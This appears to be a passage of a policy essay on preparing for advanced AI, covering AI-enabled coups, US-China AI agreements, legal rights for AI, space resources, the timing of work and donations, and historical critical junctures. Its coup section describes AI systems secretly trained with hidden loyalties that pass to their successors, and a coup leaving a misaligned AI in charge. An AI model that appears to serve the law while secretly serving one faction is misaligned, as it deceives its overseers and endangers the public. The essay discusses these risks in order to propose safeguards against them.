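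*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking could remove this check. It argues that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup, and that one could happen even in an established democracy.

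A coup of this kind might begin legally. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems, one department at a time, and insist that the systems obey the head of state personally. A general strike would then achieve little, because AI would already be doing much of the strikers' work.

An executive at an AI company might also train a system to appear to serve the law while secretly serving the executive. If that system helped to build its successors, it could pass this loyalty on to them, and an army might eventually buy one. Or a small group might keep the most capable systems to itself and use them for planning that once required staff, any of whom could have reported the plot to the police.

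Most of the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose are institutional rules. They want model specifications and government contracts to prohibit AI systems from helping with coups, and they want developers to let independent groups test whether the systems comply. Developers would also audit training data and code for hidden loyalties, apply security measures to their own senior executives, and give several independent bodies access to their best systems. The proposals call on governments to make these measures compulsory, hire technical staff for the legislature as well as the executive branch, and buy military AI from more than one supplier, so that no single person directs enough military AI to stage a coup.

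Using several suppliers helps less than it seems to, because it makes a partial compromise more likely. Suppose each supplier independently has a 5% chance of having sold systems with a hidden loyalty. If an army buys everything from one supplier, there is a 5% chance that its whole force is compromised. If it divides the order equally among three, that chance falls to 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least a third of the force is compromised rises to 14%. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way, so the army would also need the remaining systems to resist, and someone would have to decide in advance when one AI force may fire on another.

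Defence ministries and legislatures make these choices whenever they write procurement rules, and they can rewrite the rules later. But once someone has used the systems to take over, the people who would want to change the rules no longer have the power to, and the new rulers could entrench themselves using the methods described earlier.

Armies could plausibly keep human soldiers for decades in peacetime, as people who expect institutions to adopt AI slowly might argue, but an army that is losing a war has much less reason to wait for thorough testing. Others consider AI takeover a greater danger than a coup and would accept a single, well-guarded AI project to prevent it. Davidson and colleagues advise against centralising development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. A coup meant to serve one person could also leave a misaligned AI system in charge, because the plotters would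 have to trust AI systems with weapons while removing the people who could keep those systems in check.

Giving a legislature's staff and the courts the same AI systems the president has would spread little dangerous knowledge, since few extra people would gain access. I think this is the most useful of the proposals, because it needs no new technology and would be worth having even if nobody planned a coup.

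### Agreements between rival states

Two governments that both fear an AI accident may still race to build more capable systems. The table gives invented scores for how well a state does depending on whether it and its rival race or hold back.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
| State races, believing a lead is worth the danger | 4 | 1 |
| State races, believing a lead isn't worth the danger | 2 | 1 |

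Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back then scores 3q on average. For a government that thinks a lead is worth the danger, racing scores 4q + (1 − q) = 3q + 1, which is always higher. It would race even if inspectors proved its rival had stopped, unless it feared the rival would start again in response. For a government that thinks the danger outweighs the lead, racing scores 2q + (1 − q) = q + 1. It should hold back whenever q is above one half, so better verification alone could change its decision.

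Each side has a reason to describe itself as the second kind of government and its rival as the first. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reports that each country sees the other as the problem.

Even states racing to build advanced AI gain by sharing some information. If a malfunctioning AI system damages another country's power grid, its owner will want to convince the victim quickly that it was an accident. Testing methods are more awkward to share. A good test of whether a model can break into networks helps both countries avoid a dangerous release, but a rival's engineers can also use it to make their models better at hacking.

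The United States and China put two commitments in writing in September 2026. Their trade negotiators met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. According to *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果*, a Chinese-language briefing from China's Ministry of Commerce, they set up an AI dialogue led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and held its first session during the talks. They also agreed to hold the next session by the end of November and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

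The White House included the dialogue and the channel in a fact sheet after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. If the OpenAI test agents that hacked Hugging Face had got into a Chinese company instead, American officials would have had to work out whether the new channel covered the incident while the company was still investigating.

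The leaders were further apart in what they said at the September summit, where Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In China's account of the talks, covered in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. On 10 November, Bessent described a more specific plan to use the dialogue to share testing methods and set up a direct alert for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

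Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The Chinese account is more general. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", his government's preferred name for AI. The report doesn't mention a military agreement or the dialogue's second session, which was due that month. Xi may well have agreed with Trump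 in private, but until China confirms it, Bessent's statement is evidence of what the American side believes it heard.

Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The words "major" and "involved" can be interpreted loosely. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 targets a day and one officer approves them during a ten-hour shift. A human would be involved in every decision, but with 36 seconds for each target, the officer would probably approve nearly all of them.

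Compliance would also be hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for human approval, and its owner could change the software overnight. Nuclear weapons may be an easier place to start, because decisions to use them are rare and leaders already expect to make those decisions themselves. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new dialogue began, called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

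Even that statement covers only the final decision. AI could still interpret the radar data that a president sees, or recommend a response. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, think a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. They say the two countries need to find red lines both can accept, and suggest that scholars and retired officers keep working on these while official talks are slow.

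The new dialogue could end as easily as the last one did. American and Chinese officials held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but according to Asia Society, those talks ended with the change of government in Washington. The 2026 dialogue involves more senior leaders and is part of a regular series of trade talks, which gives both sides a reason to keep meeting. But the link to trade also means that trade disputes could disrupt it, and the current tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

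Bessent says that competition won't affect the military understanding. But he also says that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and his government tightened its chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Either side could abandon the commitments made so far with almost no loss, but a military's dependence on systems that act too fast for people to follow would be much harder to undo, because neither side could slow its own systems without exposing itself to the other's.

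### The legal and moral status of AI systems

Legislators have begun to decide whether an AI system can be a legal person, mostly by ruling it out. In 2022 Idaho passed a law against recognising AI as a legal person, and Utah did the same in 2024. Earlier, in 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", partly to settle who pays for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected, and the Commission never proposed it.

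An early rule can last even if nobody thought about it carefully. In 1886, the US Supreme Court's reporter added a note to a railway tax case, recording the chief justice's remark that a constitutional guarantee of equal protection covered corporations. The court's written opinion didn't decide that point, but later judges cited the case as if it had, and American corporations still have the protection. Rights also tend to last because they give their holders the means to defend them, such as money for lawyers.

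*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* counts the rights of digital beings among its grand challenges and recommends designing institutions for them early. People could do great harm by granting these beings either too many rights or too few.

Votes are the clearest case of granting too much, because software can be copied. Suppose a country gives one vote to each of 1,000 AI systems and to every copy of them. If the number of copies grew tenfold a year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues use for AI researchers, it would take a little over five years for AI voters to outnumber the roughly 155 million Americans who voted in 2024. Whoever controlled the copying would control elections well before then. A later parliament could try to withdraw the vote, but AI voters would have helped to elect that parliament.

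Property rights for AI systems would shift power more slowly. If AI systems owned 1% of a country's wealth, and their wealth grew by 20% a year while everyone else's grew by 3%, they would own half of the total after about 30 years without needing to break any law. Their wealth could keep compounding because they would have no retirement to pay for and no heirs to divide an estate. Taxes could slow this down if people still wrote the tax laws.

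Granting AI systems too few rights could be just as serious if some of them can suffer. A company that mistreats one such system might run millions of copies of it, and people who profit from this would resist change. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, it paid slave owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's yearly spending. Enslaved people could plainly suffer and say so, but what an AI system says about its feelings is much weaker evidence, because its developer can train it to claim or deny them.

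Experts disagree about whether AI systems should have rights. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued in 2025 that companies shouldn't build AI that seems conscious, because people would start to campaign for its rights and citizenship. The legal scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein defend some rights for reasons that don't depend on whether AI has feelings. They argue that an AI system able to own property, make contracts and sue would have more to gain from trading with people than from fighting them.

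The argument that property rights would give AI systems a reason to keep the peace is strongest while those systems still need something that people provide. If they come to produce everything more cheaply themselves, trade will give them less reason to keep the peace, and the property rights will already have made them richer. The proposed rights would therefore be safest with a limit on total holdings or an expiry date.

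Different rights need separate decisions, since some are far easier to withdraw than others. A company can let a model end abusive conversations, as Anthropic did with some Claude models in 2025, and reverse that the next day. It can also store a retired model's weights at little cost, so that it can make amends if people later conclude that the model mattered morally. A ban on every form of legal status for AI can also be repealed, though this will get harder each year as businesses come to rely on it. I would treat votes for systems that can be copied differently, because granting them by mistake could leave people without the power to reverse the decision.

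### Space resources

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes races to grab resources beyond Earth among its challenges, because the first country or company to start could outgrow everyone else without attacking anyone. This could happen if AI and robots could build factories in space that then built more factories. A country that wants more land on Earth has to take it from someone, but nobody owns the asteroids, and the Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth.

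The advantage of a head start depends on how quickly the factories multiply. If their number doubles every year and one country starts three years before its rival, it will have eight times as many factories for as long as both grow at the same rate. If each country claims whatever resources it reaches, the leader will hold eight-ninths of the accessible resources once none are left to claim. With a doubling time of ten years, the same head start would give it only 55%.

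The main law on space is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Under it, space is "not subject to national appropriation by claim of sovereignty", countries may not put nuclear weapons in orbit, and each government must supervise its own companies. The treaty doesn't settle whether a company may keep what it mines. The United States decided in 2015 that American companies could, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. Critics of these laws argue that selling an asteroid piece by piece amounts to appropriating it.

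Countries have hardly changed the Outer Space Treaty in almost six decades, and the United States, Russia and China never joined a stricter agreement on the Moon, adopted in 1979. The treaty has lasted partly because few people could make money by breaking it, and any country can leave with one year's notice. Its age is therefore poor evidence that it, or whatever governments agree next, would survive a race for resources worth more than the whole economy on Earth.

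Governments have an opportunity to fill the gap in about 2027, when a working group of the UN's space committee is due to finish recommended principles for mining and other uses of space resources. The principles wouldn't be binding, but they could still influence national laws, because governments tend to copy existing wording when they write them. The UN's *Pact for the Future* (2024) also mentioned a fourth UN conference on outer space in 2027, but only as a possibility, so it would be unwise to plan around that date.

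Decisions about settling other stars are much less likely to matter soon. The nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.2 light years away, and a spacecraft travelling as fast as Voyager 1 would take about 75,000 years to get there. The journey would take 42 years at a tenth of the speed of light, but nobody has built a craft that comes close to that speed. Each kilogram would need at least the energy released by 100,000 tonnes of TNT, and the craft would also need a way to stop.

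The first probe to launch would not necessarily arrive first. One that left 20 years later at twice the speed would reach the nearest star a year earlier. A few years' delay in setting the rules would therefore do little harm, unless the first settlers could prevent others from launching.

MacAskill and Moorhouse would reply that a century of progress in a decade could bring these technologies much closer, and that settlers who reached a star system might be able to defend it permanently. Even if both are true, interstellar settlement would first require an enormous industry within the solar system. Rules for that industry would affect who could go further, and people will learn far more about whether this is possible before anyone has to allocate stars. Legal work on asteroid mining therefore covers most of what can usefully be done now about interstellar settlement.

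### Which comes first, and which could people reverse?

| Decision | Next known date | Easier to reverse | Hardest to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commands AI forces and officials | None; each new contract | Procurement rules | A successful seizure of power |
| What the US and China promise each other | Mid-December 2026, G20 summit | Every commitment so far | Reliance on weapons too fast for people to control |
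| Legal status of AI systems | None; any legislature could act | Bans, and basic protections | Votes for systems that can be copied |
| Who may use space resources | 2027, UN principles | Non-binding principles | A large lead in space industry |

The decisions with the nearest dates would be easier to reverse than some events that have no date. Trump and Xi can revise anything they say in Miami when they next meet, and the UN's principles will not be binding. A seizure of power could be permanent, but there is no set date to prompt a legislature to prepare for it. Governments are likely to buy AI systems for ordinary reasons, such as saving money, long before those systems could run an army, and the early contracts may set the terms for later ones.

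I would put the decision about control over AI forces first, because it could lead to a permanent loss and officials are already starting to make the choices involved. Giving AIs the vote could be almost as hard to reverse, but no major government is considering it, so legislators can wait for better evidence.

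## Which decisions need work now, and which can wait?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* rejects much of the argument that most of the hard decisions should be left to better AI. That argument extends the all-or-nothing view of AI takeover. It holds that only alignment work is useful now, because a misaligned superintelligence would make preparations for space law or AI rights pointless, and an aligned one could do that work better.

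Some work can wait until AI can do it. Suppose ten chemists spend three years searching for new drugs by hand. If AI could later do 1,000 person-years of the same search every month, it would repeat their 30 person-years in about a day. The chemists would have helped only the patients who needed a drug before AI could do the search.

The argument fails if the problem arrives before the help does, or if people lose the chance to use a solution while they wait. It also assumes that whoever controls the AI will ask it for help and take its advice.

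### Problems that arrive before the help

A group that wants to seize a country needs AI that can replace soldiers and officials, which may come well before AI that can govern wisely. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the danger of a human takeover to come earlier than the danger of an AI takeover, because human plotters already have money, official positions and perhaps troops. A later superintelligence might be able to work out how to restore democracy, but the new rulers would control it. Solving alignment wouldn't help, since an aligned system would do what those rulers wanted.

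AI may also disrupt public debate before anyone can use AI to work out good rules against manipulation. Advertisers spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year online and quickly learn which messages work, so they have the money and the data to make AI more persuasive.

People can sometimes postpone a decision until they have better advice. For example, governments could agree that nobody will send settlement probes beyond the solar system without wide approval. Nobody can launch one yet, so governments would give up little by agreeing, and better-advised people could decide later who gets which stars.

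### Chances that disappear early

Countries are now settling norms and laws on autonomous weapons, and these could affect how large a drone army each country builds later. If diplomats wait for superintelligence before proposing limits, several armies may already depend on the weapons. Waiting poses the same problem for the UN's work on space resources.

Institutions also have delays that better advice can't remove. In 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one cause was a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice. Faster data analysis would not have shortened that period, so someone would have had to change the rule before the emergency.

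Elections and appointments run on fixed schedules too. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay by Toby Ord, divides a forecast by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo into presidential terms. The forecast gives a 28% chance that AI as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual work arrives in the current term, 35% for the next term and 37% for later. On this forecast, the winner of the 2028 election is more likely than any other president to be in office when such AI arrives. Voters who want a careful president at that point would have to elect one before they see the technology.

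Whoever is in office must also be able to use good advice. In early 2025, American and British civil servants doing sensitive work couldn't easily use the best models available to the public. Governments can fix this by changing purchasing rules, agreeing confidentiality terms with developers and training staff. It will be harder to get leaders to listen to advice they dislike, since many already choose advisers partly for loyalty. They may find an AI system that has made accurate public forecasts for several years more persuasive than a better but newer one.

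### A bargain that must come before the race is decided

Suppose two countries are racing to build superintelligence and the winner will control all the world's resources. The trailing country has a 20% chance of winning. The leader offers it a guaranteed 20% of resources, whoever wins. Suppose also that each country gets less from extra resources the more it already has, so that

value = √(share of resources).

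For the trailing country, a guaranteed 20% is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.2 × √1 = 0.20. The leader gains too, because a guaranteed 80% is worth √0.8, or about 0.89, while an 80% chance of everything is worth 0.80. Both should therefore sign before the outcome is known. Once the leader has won, keeping everything is worth 1 and sharing is worth 0.89, so it no longer has a reason to offer the deal.

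The chance to agree shrinks before it disappears. A country with probability p of winning will accept any guaranteed share s larger than p², since √s > p whenever s > p². The table applies this rule to both sides.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the trailing side would accept | Most the leader would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 80% | 4% | 36% |
| 95% | 0.25% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 2% |
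| 100% | nothing | nothing |

A trailing country that waits until the leader is 99% sure of winning can hope for 2% at most.

The example depends on value rising with the square root of resources. If value rose in direct proportion to resources, a guaranteed 20% would be worth as much as a 20% chance of everything, and neither side would gain from a deal unless the race was dangerous. A ruler who mainly wants to dominate others might even prefer the gamble. Overconfidence can also prevent a deal. If each country thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, each will insist on at least 64% of the resources, and no division can satisfy both.

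Enforcement is the hardest part, because the winner could ignore any court. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that credible promises would be very difficult to make and hope that AI will help. Until it does, a deal would be safer if each country kept control of something the other needed, such as part of the supply chain for AI chips.

The same reasoning applies within a country. Almost all Americans might agree today that no small group should be able to take over the government, because hardly anyone expects to belong to that group. People who later expect to belong to it will have more power to block restrictions meant to prevent a takeover, and a motive to do so.

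### Why early effort can be worth ten times more, or ten times less

Even when a chance is about to disappear, people may not know enough to use it well. Ord calls this problem near-sightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and how to deal with it. Someone might spend ten years on one approach to AI safety, then learn that the danger came from something else, that companies would have done the work anyway, or that new tools had made it easy. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 would be less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later.

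Other kinds of work are worth more if people do them early. Ord lists setting a better course for a whole field, improving one's own skills or organisation, and recruiting others. He thought early work of these kinds might be worth ten times as much as usual. He also considered work with stages that can't overlap, as when builders must finish one floor of a skyscraper before starting the next. He was least sure about this factor, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of only a couple of years.

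Short AI timelines weaken the case for recruiting first and doing specific work later. Ord wrote when expert surveys suggested that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away. If a movement grows by 20% a year, one early recruit leads to about 95 people after 25 years, but only about 2.5 after five. Near-sightedness also matters less, because engineers can test their ideas on systems that may closely resemble the dangerous ones. A project with four one-year stages has to start within a year if the decision is five years away.

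Ord's own forecast is now very wide. In *Broad Timelines*, he puts the median date for transformative AI at 2038, with a 10% chance that it arrives within three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century. He defines transformative AI as AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if misaligned. In August 2026, he told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months.

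On this forecast, long projects lose less value than many people assume. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. Direct work on safety and governance is more valuable now because the field is small and returns diminish as it grows. Considering both effects, Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time. He thinks governments do too little to prepare for early AI, while specialists may be planning too heavily around it.

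The 80% figure covers only the risk of finishing too late. A plan can also lose value if transformative AI arrives long after the plan is finished. By 2035, different companies may lead the industry and the main technology may have changed, so Ord is less enthusiastic about plans that depend on today's firms and officials.

Rules can become outdated in the same way. American limits on chip exports to China make sense if advanced AI arrives soon. But Ord warns that by 2035 the limits would have given China 13 years of added incentive to build its own chip industry, and China might be ahead as a result. A mistaken early rule may last as long as a good one, for the same reasons. Legislators can reduce this risk by giving rules an expiry date, or by specifying the harm to prevent instead of the machine that might cause it.

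### Should donors wait?

Money can wait more easily than labour, because a donor can invest it. In *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’…* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), the economist Philip Trammell argues that donors who care about the distant future should usually invest and give later. American shares have returned about 7% a year over the past century. At that rate, money doubles roughly every decade and grows about a thousandfold in 100 years. Later donors will also know more. Two centuries ago, nobody could have known that mosquito nets would prevent malaria. The best time to spend may also still be ahead, a possibility discussed in the hinge of history debate.

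Most donors are less patient than this, which strengthens Trammell's conclusion. If others are already spending quickly on a cause, a patient donor can leave current spending to them. Trammell (2020) finds that the patient donor should often invest everything until they are rich enough to pay the others to spend more slowly.

A fund that waits for centuries may not survive. Trammell gives the example of waqfs, Islamic charitable endowments that, as he recalls, came to own between a tenth and a third of some economies. Many lasted a long time, but they eventually lost much of their wealth to expropriation and the First World War. Trustees may also drift from the founder's aims, or keep pursuing those aims after everyone else has realised the aims were wrong.

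Trammell made an exception for AI. If it is likely to transform the world within about ten years, he told Wiblin and colleagues, donors have a brief and important opportunity to spend. If it will take longer, he finds it unclear whether they should spend now. The reason to hurry is that spending might reduce the risk, not just that the risk exists. If humanity faced a 1% yearly risk of extinction that nobody could reduce, the effective return on savings would fall only from 7% to 6%.

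In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (July 2026), MacAskill and Tom Davidson suggest that even if AI comes soon, donors should invest now and spend most of their money during the explosion. The donors' investments might grow 10 to 100 times, and charities could expand quickly by using AI workers instead of searching for staff.

Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, reports that a draft of the argument had large donors giving about 5% of their philanthropic budgets before the end of 2029, and proposes 30–50% instead. Suppose $1 billion given today would be half of all the money going to a cause. If the donor waits until it grows to $10 billion, other people's AI stock will have grown too. Carol N imagines $100 billion a year in future giving becoming $1 trillion, which would cut the donor's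 share to 1%. The $100 billion figure is close to Ransohoff's highest projection for all causes combined, but even if it were a tenth as large, the donor's share would fall from half to about a tenth.

New organisations also need time to find out what works and to earn trust, and AI may not shorten that time much. MacAskill shares this worry. He thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, and often favours spending now on things that will help donors give well later. A commenter on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* adds that people will know more next year mainly because of what they try this year. Donors would therefore learn less if they all waited.

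Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, offers a middle course. He assumes that money is useless after a sudden transformation, and that a donor who knew the date would give equal amounts each year until then. If the date is equally likely to be five or ten years away, the donor should spread half the money over five years and the other half over ten. That means giving 15% of the original sum each year for five years, then 5% each year for the next five. Using a wider range of dates with a median of seven years, Dickens recommends giving about 20% in the first year and less in later years. His model leaves out investment returns, so someone who shares MacAskill's hopes for AI stocks would give more slowly. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* concluded in 2022 that funders should probably be spending more.

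### Four questions, two cases

Someone deciding whether to start a piece of work now can ask:

1. Will the problem arrive before AI that can help solve it?
2. Will a good chance to act disappear before that help arrives?
3. Does the work take years that better AI couldn't shorten?
4. Will the work still be useful if today's forecasts are wrong?

Answering yes to question 4 and at least one other question is a good reason to start. If the answer to question 4 is no, it is usually better to wait or find a more general version of the work.

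| Question | Training regulators' technical staff | Preparing rules for nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Problem before help? | Yes, regulators already have to assess models | Probably not |
| 2. Chance disappears? | Partly, as new regulators settle into habits | No known deadline |
| 3. Takes years? | Yes, to recruit people and give them experience | A treaty would, but drafting might not |
| 4. Useful if forecasts are wrong? | Mostly | Mostly not |

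The EU's AI Office can already enforce its rules, so its staff need to learn how to do so now rather than wait for superintelligence to teach them. A two-year training scheme that starts in January 2027 would probably finish in time, with a chance of about 72% on Kokotajlo's forecast and more than 90% on Ord's. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that governments also raise pay for technical experts and stop rejecting skilled applicants who lack formal qualifications.

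The main objection to training safety testers is that AI may soon run the tests better than any trainee. That is a reason to spend less time teaching particular tests and more time teaching people to judge evidence, such as how to tell whether a company has tested the model it plans to release. Even if AI runs every test, an official still has to decide which AI to trust and whether the results are good enough. Someone who expects transformative AI within two years should favour hiring experienced testers over training graduates.

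Nanotechnology here means machines that could build things molecule by molecule, not the tiny particles already used in sunscreen. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to come late in a period of very fast progress, when people would already have excellent AI advice. Anyone drafting licensing rules today would have to guess what the machines will look like, what they will be able to make and who will own them. If the guesses are wrong, the rules could exempt dangerous machines and burden harmless ones.

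The case for waiting is weaker for a treaty, because governments can take years to negotiate one and very fast progress might leave them only months. But they could prepare without knowing anything about nanotechnology, by setting up an inspection agency or agreeing on a procedure for emergency talks. Either would be just as useful for engineered viruses. MacAskill and Moorhouse would still want a few people to become experts in nanotechnology now, since it could affect other problems. If those experts found that someone could build such machines with existing tools, the answer to question 1 would change, and governments should start working on the rules immediately.

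## Can critical junctures be recognised before they pass?

Anyone deciding whether a piece of work can wait has to guess when the chance to use it will disappear. Historians can see in hindsight when a choice was no longer open, but people living through the events have often raised false alarms and sometimes overlooked the decision that mattered.

### How historians measure a juncture

Capoccia and Kelemen use two measures of how critical a juncture was. The probability jump is how far the chance of an outcome rose, starting from its lowest point just before or during the juncture. Temporal leverage is how long the effects lasted divided by how long the juncture lasted, so two years of open choice followed by sixty years of settled rules gives 30. A formula combines them:

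criticalness = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀).

P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is the length of the juncture and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. Taking the logarithm of the time ratio stops events from scoring highly just because they are old. With a time ratio of 30, a decision that raises a probability from 0.1 to 0.6 scores about 1.1, while one that raises it from 0.9 to 0.95 scores about 0.16. Capoccia and Kelemen intend the formula to show what rival accounts disagree about. They don't expect historians to calculate scores, since nobody knows the probabilities.

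One of their examples is January 1933, when about a dozen German politicians could still have set up a military government instead of making Hitler chancellor. The juncture lasted a month and the regime lasted twelve years, so the leverage, which is the second duration divided by the first, was 144.

Measuring from the lowest point also captures near misses. Suppose a constitution's chance of surviving the decade starts at 95%, falls to 40% during a crisis and then recovers to 95%. Comparing before and after shows no change, but the rise from the lowest point is 55 percentage points. To estimate that low point, historians have to work out which alternatives the people in charge seriously considered and how close they came to choosing one.

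Soifer (2009), in *What is a Critical Juncture?*, separates permissive conditions, which loosen the usual constraints, from productive conditions, which then determine the result. In the example of the town, the empty farmland is a permissive condition and the council's reasons for preferring a grid are productive ones. Permissive conditions are often easier to see early, but they can last for decades without leading to anything. Capoccia recounts in *Critical Junctures* that Britons had demanded parliamentary reform since the mid-eighteenth century, mostly in hard times. The historical sociologist Thomas Ertman attributes the Reform Act of 1832 to choices that a few politicians made between 1827 and 1835. Tracking the demand alone would not have been enough to predict the decade in which reform came.

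### What goes wrong when people try to predict

Researchers who identify critical junctures in hindsight tend to choose cases in which institutions changed. If they find that bread prices rose before each of ten revolutions, they still know little about whether rising prices predict revolution until they check how often prices rose and no revolution followed.

The effects of a recent event are also unknown. Collier and Munck (2017), in *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges*, state the rule as "no legacy, no critical juncture". If they are right, nobody can confirm a juncture until its effects have lasted, however good the evidence at the time. Capoccia and Kelemen's definition is more useful for prediction because it depends on what people's choices could change at that moment.

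Even specialists have to revise their views as events unfold. Collier and Munck (2022), in *Tradition and Innovation in Critical Juncture Research*, describe how Kenneth Roberts rewrote his account of Latin America's market reforms several times while he waited to see which party systems would emerge. Another contributor to their book, Timothy Scully, tested whether Pinochet's dictatorship had destroyed Chile's political centre and concluded that it had not. Early evidence can still rule out some claims. If every country's parties had responded to the market reforms in the same way, Roberts's theory would have failed at once.

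A shock is easier to recognise than a juncture. On the morning of 11 September 2001, the political scientist Sidney Tarrow told a colleague that the world had changed that day. He says in *The World Changed Today!* (2017) that this came from horror at the falling towers, not from analysis. Some of the changes that followed were small and hard to foresee, such as American courts letting private contractors invoke state secrecy in patent and employment disputes. Other shocks produce no juncture in the institution a researcher is studying. Collier and Munck note that the Great Depression did not directly drive the changes in Latin American labour politics that Collier had studied.

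Politicians and campaigners have reasons to call every moment decisive. Suppose 10 years in every 100 are real junctures for some institution, and leaders announce a turning point in 90% of those years and half of the others. They will be right 9 times and wrong 45 times, so one announcement in six is correct. Announcements can also change events. Jedlička cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of customers who expect their bank to fail, withdraw their money and so cause the failure.

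People miss real junctures too. On New Year's Day 1933, the *Frankfurter Zeitung*, a leading liberal newspaper, told its readers that the Nazi assault on the democratic state had been beaten back. In 1957, the six governments negotiating the Treaty of Rome accepted Article 177, a junior German customs official's suggestion that lets national courts ask the European Court of Justice how to interpret European law. None of the governments foresaw that it would help turn their treaties into something close to a constitution. Capoccia and Kelemen consider the adoption of Article 177 more critical than the court's rulings of 1963 and 1964, which made European law superior to national law. The court wanted that power and had a steady supply of cases, so it could have made the same rulings later.

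Callen, Weigel and Yuchtman (2024) are more optimistic in *Experiments about institutions*. They argue that researchers can identify junctures as they happen by looking for deep uncertainty about future institutions. If people's expectations differ widely, several outcomes may still be possible. They tested the idea with surveys from Afghanistan during the war between the Taliban and the republic.

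Surveys of this kind would be cheap to repeat and would create a record that nobody could change afterwards. But a few people can settle a question in private while opinion on it is still divided. The method would also have missed Article 177, because hardly anyone had a view on it.

### Collingridge's dilemma and policy windows

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma that makes timing harder still. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know the effects, the technology is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. As an example of how hard it is to foresee effects, he cites an early British royal commission on motor cars, which worried most about the dust that cars raised on untarred roads.

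Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, see the same problem in AI. They add that intervening can become less effective as evidence of a risk accumulates. Closing a border, for example, does the most good before a disease has spread, when officials know least about it. Kolt et al. want regulators to have the staff and powers to act early, and rules that can change as information arrives.

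Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would solve the problem. He advised people to prefer decisions they could correct quickly and easily. This helps even when nobody can tell whether a moment is a juncture, because a choice is less critical when it is easier to reverse.

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon described a policy window as a short period in which advocates can attach a prepared proposal to a problem that politicians want to solve. He drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon found that some windows open on known dates, such as those created by elections, budgets and expiring laws, while others open without notice after plane crashes or scandals.

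Someone who wants a rule on testing AI models can plan for the new Congress in January 2027, but not for an accident that might persuade its members to pass one. A policy window may not be a critical juncture, because the decisions made in it can be easy to reverse. Congress passes budgets every year, for example, and next year's can undo most of this year's.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

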